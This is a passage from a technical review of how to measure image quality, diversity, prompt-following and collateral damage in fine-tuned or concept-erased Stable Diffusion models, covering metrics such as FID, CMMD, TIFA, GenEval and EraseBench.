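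Lee and Pak explain the reversal through *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. On COCO, FID followed recall more closely than precision, so a model scored well mostly by covering the full range of photographs. Fine-tuning that made a model's images messier but more varied could therefore lower, and so improve, its FID on COCO. Six reference collections are a small sample for a general theory, but the COCO result is directly relevant to utility checks because so many of them use COCO.

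### Sample size

FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average, because random errors in the estimated means and covariances make two sets of images look further apart than they are. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared two samples of real images from the same collection, so the distance should have been zero. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each sample and 1.99 with 25,000.

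Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the error shrinks in proportion to the number of generated images, *N*:

$$\text{average FID from } N \text{ images} \approx \text{true FID} + \frac{K}{N}$$

The constant *K* differs between generators, so using the same *N* for both models does not fully solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with identical designs and found that which one had the better FID depended on how many images they used. A lightly tuned model probably has nearly the same *K* as its base model, so comparing the two is safer than comparing unrelated models. Heavy fine-tuning makes a similar *K* less likely.

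The formula also gives a way to correct the score. Suppose a model's true FID is 15 and its *K* is 30,000. On average it will score 18 with 10,000 images and 16.5 with 20,000. Doubling the second score and subtracting the first cancels the errors and gives 33 − 18 = 15. Chong and Forsyth's version, FID∞, computes the score at 15 sample sizes, fits a straight line against 1/*N*, and takes the line's value at 1/*N* = 0. The correction is approximate, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no estimator of FID can be unbiased for every distribution.

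Newer corrections need fewer images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, extended the same idea to also cancel the next, smaller error term. On models trained on ImageNet, their estimator was about as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000. This could save a lot of computing for a developer who tests many checkpoints.

Jayasumana and colleagues found that uncorrected FID needed more than 20,000 images to score Stable Diffusion reliably on COCO. With 2,048 images or fewer, the covariance matrix also has directions in which the sample does not vary, and the matrix square root in the formula becomes numerically unstable. Some software then returns complex numbers or an error. FID is therefore unsuitable for a group of 300 near-neighbour prompts.

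### Resizing and compression

Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces images of 512 by 512 pixels, which the tester has to shrink for Inception-v3. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank the same face photographs with two common image libraries and computed the FID between the two resulting sets. It was 4.36, when it should have been close to zero. One of the libraries did not blur the photographs enough before discarding pixels, which left jagged edges that changed the features.

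File format also affects FID. When Parmar and colleagues saved small photographs as JPEGs at a common quality setting, their FID from the uncompressed originals was about 21, though a person could hardly tell the two sets apart. Compression can also improve FID, which fell from 4.00 to 3.48 when the team lightly compressed the output of a GAN trained on JPEG photographs of churches.

Most of these effects cancel when both models' images go through the same code, but not when a tester takes the base model's FID from someone else's paper. The effects also help explain how different papers can report different FIDs for the same tuned model. Parmar and colleagues recommend storing images as lossless PNG files and resizing them with a method that prevents jagged edges. Their released program, clean-fid, handles the resizing consistently.

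### Disagreement with human judges

Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs, so it detects crude damage. But FID can improve when the damage is subtler. Jayasumana and colleagues took images from Muse, a text-to-image model that builds each picture from a grid of discrete codes, and replaced a random 20% of the codes. The pictures became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. They found the same pattern when they distorted images from Stable Diffusion.

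The same team also stopped Muse early to produce worse images and asked people to compare them with the full version's, using 1,633 prompts and the same seeds. Three raters judged each pair. They preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons, but FID favoured the version that had stopped early:

| Measure (lower is better) | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
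| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

This evidence covers one pair of settings for one model, and it comes from a paper that proposes CMMD as a replacement for FID. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) provide much broader evidence in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They had over 1,000 paid participants judge whether images from 41 generators were real or fake, and collected 207,000 responses. Except on one dataset of tiny images, no common measure that used Inception features correlated strongly with people's judgments. Diffusion models generally produced the most convincing images, but FID often ranked GANs above them.

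Stein and colleagues traced much of the problem to Inception-v3 itself. On photographs of faces, for example, the features that most affected the distance often came from outside the face. Each generator in their study was trained on a single image collection, so the result may not carry over exactly to Stable Diffusion, but testers still have good reason to try features from other networks.

### KID, CMMD and distances on DINOv2 features

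A distance between image sets has two replaceable parts: the network that supplies the features and the formula that compares them. KID (Kernel Inception Distance) keeps the Inception features but changes the formula to the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here *x* and *x′* are features of two images from one set, *y* and *y′* are features of two images from the other, and *k* is a function that scores how similar two images are. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. KID's main advantage over FID is that its standard estimate has no bias from sample size. However, a better formula still can't detect damage that the features don't capture, as the Muse test shows.

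CMMD, the measure that Jayasumana and colleagues propose, changes both parts. It uses features from CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions, and scores similarity with

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

Published CMMD values are 1,000 times the raw result. In tests on Stable Diffusion, CMMD gave consistent values even with small sets of images, so it can be used for groups of prompts that are too small for FID. But in one large mixed set, failures confined to a small share of the images have little effect on CMMD, as with FID. If 1% of images go wrong, the CMMD distance is only one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them did.

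Another option keeps FID's formula but takes features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. Stein and colleagues found that this change made the distance agree much better with human judges. They also found that, with the same features, Fréchet and MMD distances ranked models almost identically, which suggests that the features matter more than the formula. The DINOv2 version still overestimates distances for small samples. It also doesn't remove the problem with COCO, since Lee and Pak found that both KID and the DINOv2 distance still depended on the reference collection.

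The feature network should also be independent of the model under test. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tested a new image generation method in nine settings. The method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine and the best CMMD in eight. The remaining setting used a model that itself generates images from DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent check there, according to the paper. By the same reasoning, if a fine-tuning method uses CLIP in its loss, the tester should rely more on the DINOv2 distance.

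| Distance | When to use it |
|---|---|
| FID | To compare with earlier papers, with 30,000 images and identical processing |
| KID | To check whether a small difference in FID is due to sample-size bias |
| CMMD | As a main measure of quality, or for small groups of prompts |
| DINOv2 distance | As a main measure with large sets, or when the fine-tuning used CLIP |

These distances may all be unsuitable for specialised images. *M3-Score* (2026), which concerns generated X-rays and other medical scans, points out that KID still uses Inception's features, which are poorly matched to such images, and that CLIP was also trained mainly on everyday images.

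### Learned preference scores

Preference scores come from networks that take a prompt and an image and predict how much people will like the image. ImageReward was trained on human feedback on generated images. PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports that ImageReward matches human rankings better than FID or CLIPScore do, and that its values are more spread out than CLIPScore's, which makes it easier to tell good images from bad ones.

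Preference scores are especially practical for a before-and-after test because every image gets its own score, so the tester can apply the paired calculation and acceptance margin described earlier to each group of prompts. They need no reference photographs, so the choice of COCO doesn't affect them. They can also reveal when FID is misleading. Lee and Pak cite a case in which the generation setting with the best FID had the worst ImageReward.

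These scores reflect the tastes of the people who supplied the training data. A glossy picture of three cups may score higher than a plain picture of the four cups the prompt requested, so a preference score can't replace a test of prompt-following. Some developers use these scores as training targets. If the model was fine-tuned to raise its ImageReward score, a higher ImageReward score is weak evidence of better images, and the tester should use a different score or ask people to judge the images.

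### Measuring diversity

A model that draws the same attractive dog for every seed could get a very high preference score. FID responds to lost variety through the covariance matrix, but it doesn't show whether variety fell or rose. In the one-feature example, changing the standard deviation from 1 to either 0.5 or 1.5 gives a distance of 0.25.

The Vendi score measures variety directly. The tester generates *n* images from one prompt and fills an *n* by *n* table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its eigenvalues *λ* gives the score:

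$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The result behaves like a count of distinct images. Ten identical images score 1, and ten completely different ones score 10. Five copies of one picture and five of another, unrelated picture give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and the rest zero, so the score is 2.

Stein and colleagues show why the tester should calculate it separately for each prompt or subject. They compared an image generator under weak and strong guidance. Strong guidance made the images within each class more alike, as the per-class scores correctly showed. But the score for all classes together rose with almost every feature network they tried, because it mostly measured differences between classes. Recall can also measure coverage, but they found it hard to estimate reliably from the 100 or so images available per class.

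ZID, which Chen proposes in *What FID Hides*, measures the overall distance between two sets of images and shows whether variety rose or fell. It correctly identified the loss of variety that strong guidance caused in two image generators. ZID also tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance, but this is less useful here because a tuned model is supposed to differ from its base model, and a large enough sample will nearly always show that it does.

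For a tuned model, the per-prompt Vendi score is probably the simplest choice. A tester could use the original and tuned models to generate 100 images each for 50 prompts, including some close to the target concept, and compare the two scores for each prompt. Laria and colleagues list reduced variety among the known side effects of DreamBooth training, so a model tuned on five photographs of one dog is worth testing on the prompt "a dog" even if its FID has not changed.

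## Checking whether images still match the prompt

A tuned model can produce sharp, varied pictures that show two dogs when the prompt specified three. FID does not use the prompt, so testers need other measures to detect this error. The most common is CLIPScore, which gives each image one number for its overall similarity to the text. Newer tests check objects, counts, colours and positions separately. In two 2026 studies of safety-tuned models, the newer tests revealed losses that FID did not detect and that looked small on CLIPScore.

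### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the measure to judge captions written for photographs. CLIP converts the image into a vector *v* and the text into a vector *c*, each with 512 numbers in the version they used. The score depends on the angle between the two:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. Papers on image generation usually drop the factor and report either the cosine or 100 times the cosine, so scores of 0.265 and 26.5 are equivalent. Different versions of CLIP also give different values.

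CLIPScore is fairly good at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues changed one noun in correct captions, for example from "motorcycle" to "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher than the altered one 87% of the time.

CLIPScore does much worse when an image shows the right things in the wrong arrangement. The Winoground benchmark tests this with sets of two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIPScore matched a whole set correctly only 7.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people.

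CLIP's training probably explains much of this. CLIP learns to match an image with its own caption instead of the captions of other images, most of which describe quite different scenes. A vector that records "dogs" and "beach" but loses the number of dogs will usually still match the right caption. If the prompt is "three red cups and a blue bowl", a picture of four blue cups and a red bowl contains every object and colour in the prompt and may score almost as well as a correct picture. Yousaf and colleagues show cases where a safety-tuned model left out a yellow beak or drew the wrong vases, yet its image scored higher than the base model's correct one.

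### TIFA: questions from the prompt

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replace the single similarity score with a list of questions. For the prompt "A photo of three dogs", the steps are:

1. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt: "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. It writes two questions about each element. For "three", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the numbers 1 to 4 as choices.
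3. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions by examining the image.

The score is the share of the *N* questions on which the answer from the image matches the answer from the prompt:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{\text{number of matching answers}}{N}$$

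Suppose all six questions remain after the third step and the image shows two dogs. The four answers about the photo and the dogs are correct, but the two about the number are wrong, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The tester can also see that the error was in the number of dogs.

TIFA's standard benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions in 12 categories. When people rated how well 800 images matched their prompts, TIFA's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The vision-language model that Hu and colleagues recommend agrees with human answers on only 84.5% of questions.

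A bias toward answering "yes" is a particular concern. Two-thirds of the questions are yes-or-no, and the language model writes them so that "yes" is correct for a faithful image. Lin and colleagues found that one vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was "no". A model with this bias would mark missing objects as present for both the base and tuned models, which would make the difference between them look smaller.

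### GenEval: object detection

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts built from templates. They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and attribute binding (giving each of two objects its own colour).

For the prompt "a photo of a white bottle and a blue sheep", an object detector searches the image for a bottle and a sheep. If it finds both, the program crops the image around each one, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose the closest of 11 colour names. An image scores 1 only if every element is right, so one with a blue bottle and a white sheep scores 0. The program also reports which colours were wrong. For position prompts, it compares the centres of the two detected objects, and for counting prompts it counts the detections.

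The standard GenEval procedure generates four images per prompt, averages the scores within each task and then averages the six tasks. On 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between annotators. Ghosh and colleagues also turned CLIPScore into a pass-or-fail test, using the best threshold for each task. It agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, and was slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours but 22 points worse on counting.

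The detector recognises only 80 kinds of object and has trouble with overlapping objects and simple drawings. If fine-tuning makes a model's pictures look more like illustrations, its GenEval score could fall even though the model follows prompts as well as before.

### T2I-CompBench++: a different rule for each skill

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tests eight skills with 300 prompts each. The last column below gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between each automatic score and human ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

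| Skill | Typical prompt | How the benchmark scores it | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "a green bench and a red car" | Separate question about each object | 0.63 |
| Texture | "a rubber ball and a plastic bottle" | Same as colour | 0.52 |
| Shape | "a rectangular clock and a long bench" | Same as colour | 0.27 |
| 2D position | "a girl on the left of a horse" | Centres of the detected objects | 0.48 |
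| 3D position | "a girl in front of a horse" | Estimated depth of the detected objects | 0.31 |
| Counting | "one pear and three knives" | Number of detected objects | 0.43 |
| Non-spatial relations | "a woman speaking to a child" | CLIPScore | 0.25 |
| Complex prompts | "a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains" | Average of three of the scores above | 0.28 |

To score an image for "a green bench and a red car", the program gives a vision-language model two questions, "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and multiplies the model's probabilities of answering "yes". If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the image scores 0.27. Counting prompts allow partial credit. If the image for "one pear and three knives" shows one pear and two knives, it scores 0.75, with a quarter point each for having a pear, having the right number of pears and having knives. Because images can earn partial scores,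 a score of 0.45 on this benchmark doesn't mean that 45% of the images were right.

The benchmark also shows how little CLIPScore can fall when images get worse. On non-spatial relations, people gave Stable Diffusion 2 an average of 0.98 out of 1. They gave a version that adds the Composable Diffusion method 0.81, which is 17% lower. CLIPScore fell by only 5%, from 0.313 to 0.298.

### VQAScore: one question about the whole prompt

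Lin and colleagues ask a vision-language model a single question about the entire prompt, such as "Does this figure show 'The moon is over the cow'?" The score is the probability that the model answers "yes", so an image with the cow above the moon might score only 0.2. Unlike CLIP, the model processes the image and the sentence together, so it can take word order into account.

The best version of VQAScore matched 46.0% of the Winoground sets correctly. With the same vision-language model, TIFA's method matched only 16.0%, about the same as guessing. Splitting a complicated sentence into questions can lose its meaning. For example, from a prompt about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sits happily, a method similar to TIFA generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?"

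The team that proposed VQAScore made this comparison, but the gap is wide. VQAScore is probably the better choice for long or intricate prompts. It doesn't show which part of the prompt the image missed, so a tester still needs TIFA or GenEval to tell whether fine-tuning damaged counting or colour.

### What FID and CLIPScore missed in safety-tuned models

Yousaf and colleagues studied methods for keeping Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing sexual images. Their list of twelve safety methods, mentioned earlier, shows how each paper measured ordinary ability:

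| Methods | Prompts or images used | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, AdvUnlearn, ESD, RECE, RACE, MACE, AlignGuard | COCO | Yes | Yes |
| SLD | COCO and a human study | Yes | Yes |
| Safe-CLIP | COCO and LAION-400M | Yes | Yes |
| STEREO | I2P, a set of unsafe prompts | Yes | Yes |
| SalUn | Classes that should remain | Yes | No |
| SafeR-CLIP | PartiPrompts | No | Yes |

They then tested several of the methods with TIFA and with the four GenEval tasks on which the base model does reasonably well. All figures except FID are out of 100.

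| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | TIFA, food only | GenEval, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 60.8 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 56.2 |
| SLD | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 58.4 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 56.7 |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 79.4 | 46.7 |
| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
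| Safe-CLIP | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 58.1 | 39.1 |

DES retrains the text encoder so that unsafe prompts produce vectors similar to those of safe ones. This lowered the model's TIFA score by 4.7 points overall and by 13 points on food questions. The benchmark has 911 food questions, so the tuned model's images failed about 118 more of them than the base model's did, far more than chance would explain. The usual measures suggested little damage, since FID improved and CLIPScore fell by only one point.

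The paper reports a 13.0% decrease for food, but the drop is 13 percentage points, or about 15% of the base score. The 6.2% overall loss it reports for DES is already relative to the base score, so comparing the two figures directly understates how uneven the damage was.

Yousaf and colleagues argue that coarse measures make these methods falsely appear to preserve the model's ordinary ability. Their results support this well for FID but less well for CLIPScore, which ranks the nine safety methods they tested in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES. A one-point fall in CLIPScore is also large compared with the chance variation of 0.02 in the ten-seed test described earlier. Part of the mistake in the earlier papers was to treat a one-point fall as negligible.

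CLIPScore was less useful for locating the damage. In the images from DES, it was close to 0.30 in every TIFA category, including food. Those scores are only for the tuned model, so it's unclear whether its food score is lower than the base model's.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the losses to safety training that pushes the vectors of different prompts too close together. Their method counteracts this and kept the TIFA score at 75.4.

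### Which skills broke first

Komaei Koma and colleagues compared 17 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fourteen of the resulting models had an FID between 17.46 and 19.10, close to the base model's 17.87, but the change in their average T2I-CompBench++ score ranged from a 1.2% gain for UCE to a 36.6% loss for AdvUnlearn. The next largest loss was 16.6%, for MACE. FID was therefore of little use for telling these fourteen models apart. The three worst models, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, did have higher FIDs, between 22.97 and 73.11, and lost 48% to 84% on the benchmark.

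Because those three models failed at nearly everything, they distort the averages for each skill. The median shows what happened under a typical method:

| Skill | Base score | Mean change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.117 | −41.4% | −31.2% |
| Colour | 0.357 | −29.4% | −15.2% |
| Texture | 0.397 | −26.0% | −13.7% |
| Counting | 0.449 | −22.9% | −4.6% |
| 3D position | 0.299 | −19.7% | −6.5% |
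| Complex prompts | 0.313 | −17.6% | −6.7% |
| Shape | 0.326 | −9.9% | +5.9% |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.308 | −6.6% | −1.6% |

Scores for position in two dimensions fell most on either measure, and 16 of the 17 methods lowered them. Colour and texture had the next largest drops. The typical method lowered the counting score by less than 5%, although the mean makes the loss look large.

The apparent resilience of non-spatial relations is due more to the benchmark's use of CLIPScore for this skill than to the models. EraseDiff scored 0.010 on colour and zero on 2D position, yet it kept 64% of the base model's score for non-spatial relations. Huang and colleagues found that, for this skill, scores from the vision-language model GPT-4V matched human judgements much better than CLIPScore did.

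On GenEval, nine of the 12 methods tested stayed within 3% of the base model's score for drawing a single object. Most did much worse when the prompt named two objects. With UCE, for example, correct single-object images went from 296 to 297 out of 320, while correct two-object images fell from 139 to 106 out of 396. A test with only single-object prompts, such as "a photo of a bench", would not have shown this drop.

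ACE and SPM preserved these skills best, with average scores at or slightly above the base model's on both benchmarks. SPM erased poorly, removing nudity for only 59% of 200 unsafe prompts, while ACE removed it for 99.5%. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving other skills. ACE is a partial exception, although it lost almost a third of its score on 2D position.

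### Different scores for the same model

The untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 should score about the same on GenEval whoever runs the test. Three teams got these results:

| GenEval task | Ghosh and colleagues | Yousaf and colleagues | Komaei Koma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Two objects | 0.36 | 0.349 | 0.351 |
| Counting | 0.35 | 0.369 | 0.281 |
| Colours | 0.73 | 0.734 | 0.707 |
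| Position | 0.01 | Not reported | 0.033 |

The counting scores differ by almost 9 percentage points, which is more than most of the tuned models in the Komaei Koma study lost. Different sampling settings or software may explain the gap. Comparisons within one study can still be sound, but subtracting one team's tuned score from another team's base score isn't a reliable way to measure damage from tuning.

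A low base score can also make a method appear to improve the model. In the same study, the shape score on T2I-CompBench++ was 0.326 for the base model and 0.378 after UCE, an apparent gain of 15.8%. But Yousaf and colleagues measured 0.38 for the untuned base model, and Huang and colleagues measured 0.358. The shape score also agrees poorly with human judgments, so the gains in shape under 11 of the 17 methods are weak evidence that erasure helped.

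The disagreement is wider for some tuned models. MACE lost 15.9% on GenEval according to Komaei Koma and colleagues and 40.5% according to Yousaf and colleagues. The teams averaged different sets of tasks, but the losses are still about 15% and 40% on the four tasks they share. Their FID scores also differ, at 18.82 and 24.87, so they may have tested different versions of MACE. Developers need to test the exact model they plan to release, because a published score for the method may not apply to it.

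#### Small counts and large percentages

Komaei Koma and colleagues report that UCE reduced the GenEval position score by 38.5%, from 0.033 to 0.020. The task has 100 prompts with four images each, so the number of correct images fell from 13 to 8 out of 400. Chance could easily account for this drop. The evidence for a real loss would be strongest if all eight of UCE's successes were among the base model's 13, and even then a two-sided paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. Yousaf and colleagues left position out of their GenEval results because the base model already did so poorly on it.

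The T2I-CompBench++ result for 2D position is more convincing, despite its low base score, because scores fell for nearly every method. Reporting the original scores and the number of images alongside the percentages lets readers judge such losses.

The same caution applies to small categories in TIFA. RECE appears to improve the shape score from 58.0 to 66.7, but that is only six more correct answers out of 69 questions.

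#### When benchmarks disagree

STEREO lost 8.4% on TIFA and 23.2% on GenEval. The results differ most clearly on counting, where its score fell from 63.6 to 61.9 on TIFA but from 36.9 to 20.9 on GenEval.

GenEval's stricter scoring is probably part of the reason. An image with two trucks instead of three scores zero on GenEval but can still get some credit on TIFA for showing trucks. Stricter scoring doesn't explain the results on the counting questions, where the vision-language model's tendency to answer "yes" may have hidden some failures. GenEval's detector may also have handled STEREO's images badly, for example because their style had changed. A person could check by counting the objects in a few dozen images on which the two tests disagree.

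TIFA scores also depend on the scoring model. Yousaf and colleagues used a newer one, Qwen-3-32B, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the original TIFA paper.

As with preference scores, a tool used to train a model is a poor measure of that model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on the best of its own images. The score for 3D position rose from 0.323 to 0.357 when they chose the images with the benchmark's own scoring tools, and to 0.330 when they used different tools. Some of the larger gain could come from the model learning to produce what the benchmark's tools score highly, although choosing with those tools may also have yielded better images.

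### Results on newer models

The most recent base model in either study is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which also dates from 2022. Yousaf and colleagues found that the safety method AlignGuard lowered its TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9. The score for activities fell by 5.4 points, while the score for counting rose by 1.1. The overall drop is smaller than most of those on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but AlignGuard also protected much less well than DES. With AlignGuard, an average of 36.5% of the unsafe and adversarial test prompts still produced unsafe images, compared with 1.0% for DES on the older model.

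Later models start from a much higher level. Huang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 [schnell] without any targeted fine-tuning:

| Skill on T2I-CompBench++ | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 [schnell] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.377 | 0.813 | 0.741 |
| 2D position | 0.125 | 0.320 | 0.286 |
| Counting | 0.446 | 0.617 | 0.619 |
| Non-spatial relations (CLIPScore) | 0.308 | 0.314 | 0.313 |

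A higher base score for position makes a real loss easier to detect. But FLUX.1's design is so different from Stable Diffusion 1.4's that it may not lose skills in the same order.

An older benchmark can also be too easy for newer systems. *RAISE* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly generates, checks and refines images. The procedure scored 0.94 on GenEval, including 100% on two objects and 98% on colours. A base model that almost never fails on such prompts could lose some ability in fine-tuning and still pass them all.

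Harder prompts help with this problem. *CompAlign* (2025) criticises T2I-CompBench++ because most of its prompts name no more than two entities, and introduces a more complex benchmark. GenAI-Bench, which Lin and colleagues released with VQAScore, has 1,600 prompts from professional designers and includes comparisons, negation and other kinds of logic. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed descriptions. Yousaf and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a sample of 100 of these, averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model scored 56.1 without DES and 44.5 with it, a relative loss of 21%, compared with 6% on TIFA. The sample is small and the two tests used different judges, but the result suggests that short prompts can understate the damage.

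A tester can also adjust the difficulty by running a large pool of prompts through the base model and keeping those it gets right between, say, 30% and 90% of the time. The final comparison then needs new images from both models. If the tester reuses the base model's images from the selection stage, some prompts will have been kept only because of lucky seeds, and the tuned model will appear to have lost ability that the base model never had.

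## Checking related and unrelated concepts for damage

Averages over mixed prompts can hide damage to single concepts, so a tester also has to check concepts one at a time. This works only if the tester picks the right concepts, and papers on erasure often pick very few. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), for example, measures preservation on Pikachu, "dog" and "legislator" in its tests on cartoon characters such as Snoopy. Four larger benchmarks choose their concepts more systematically.

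### How four benchmarks choose concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, which has over 100 concepts in four kinds of relationship:

| Relationship | Concept to erase | Concepts that should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | cat | tiger, cheetah |
| Similar artistic style | Van Gogh | Cézanne, Bernard |
| Same larger group | goldfish | guppy, koi |
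| Familiar pair | sun | moon |

Most of the candidate concepts came from language models and ImageNet's category tree, and people removed any that existing models drew badly. Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt. CLIP classifies the images, and other tools score visible distortions and answer questions about the content.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), which builds its prompts from 79 everyday objects. A prompt can give the object a size, a colour and a material, as in "a small red wooden car". Each attribute has three values or can be left out, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. The objects belong to 11 broad categories, so "red car" sits under "car", which sits under "vehicle". CLIP and three vision-language models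 check the images.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) selects neighbouring concepts automatically. Its 33 targets are celebrities, artists' styles, fictional characters and kinds of unsafe content. For each target, it takes the 100 closest terms by CLIP similarity from WordNet, a database of related words. The model generates ten images for each term from the prompt "a photo of" plus the term, and the pinpoint-ness score is the share of images that show the term.

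In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) create a set of pictures of 20 kinds of object in 60 painting styles. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures before erasing anything, and train a classifier to recognise every style and object. After erasing one style, a tester measures how often the classifier recognises the other 59 styles (in-domain retention) and the objects (cross-domain retention). The artificial styles are easy to tell apart. The classifier identified 98% of them in generated images, compared with 56.7% in a similar test based on real artists' paintings.

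### Damage to near neighbours

The table shows how often CLIP recognised the concepts that should have survived erasure in EraseBench's tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Receler, like AdvUnlearn, trains against adversarial prompts.

| Relationship | Base model | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar artistic style | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
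| Same larger group | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Familiar pair | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

The two adversarial methods damaged artists' styles much more than MACE did, but damaged similar-looking objects about as much. They also erased the target objects more thoroughly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

UCE had the highest preservation score on similar-looking objects, at 82.7%, but CLIP still recognised the erased objects in 41.8% of its images, compared with 8.7% of AdvUnlearn's. A method that barely changes the model will preserve most other concepts, so a preservation score needs to be read alongside an erasure score.

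An image can also be recognisable but poorly drawn, such as a tiger with a misplaced leg. After UCE removed "cat", the automatic score for freedom from distortions in related images fell from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below the scores for MACE and AdvUnlearn. Amara and colleagues then asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of images of concepts that should have survived. The participants generally preferred the base model's images to UCE's for overall quality and found them less distorted. The study was small, but its results agree with the automatic score.

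A model can have an excellent FID even when concepts close to the target are damaged. When Moon and colleagues used MACE to remove celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID improved slightly, from 13.20 to 12.98, but pinpoint-ness, which measures how well related concepts are preserved, halved from 0.482 to 0.241. Across all four categories of target, the base model's pinpoint-ness averaged 0.592. UCE lowered it only to 0.535, but ESD lowered it to 0.260 and Selective Amnesia, the most destructive of the seven methods, to 0.131.

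Some of the related concepts that get damaged are hard to guess. After ESD removed Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature, the number of recognisable bananas in ten images fell from eight to two. With Receler, it fell to one. Images of lemons also got worse. Moon and colleagues infer that the models had lost part of Pikachu's colour along with the character. They selected these examples by hand and used ten images per term, so UCE's fall from eight recognisable bananas to six could easily be chance, though Receler's fall to one is much less likely to be.

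#### Protecting neighbours during training

Developers can try to protect neighbouring concepts by adding them to the retain set. Amara and colleagues tried this while erasing "cat". Adding tigers and panthers improved the related images, though some distortions remained, while adding houses, elephants and boats did not prevent the distortions. As they added more cat-like animals, the model began to generate cats again. A neighbour in the retain set is also no longer a fair test prompt, so a developer who trains on tigers should test on lynxes.

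#### Conflicting rankings

The results on OPTML Group's *UnlearnCanvas* leaderboard look quite different. The first two result columns are for models with a style erased, and the last two are for models with an object erased. Each figure is the share of images in which the classifier recognised what should have remained.

| Method | Other styles | Objects | Other objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
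| ESD | 81.0% | 94.0% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| FMN | 56.8% | 46.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% |
| UCE | 60.2% | 47.7% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
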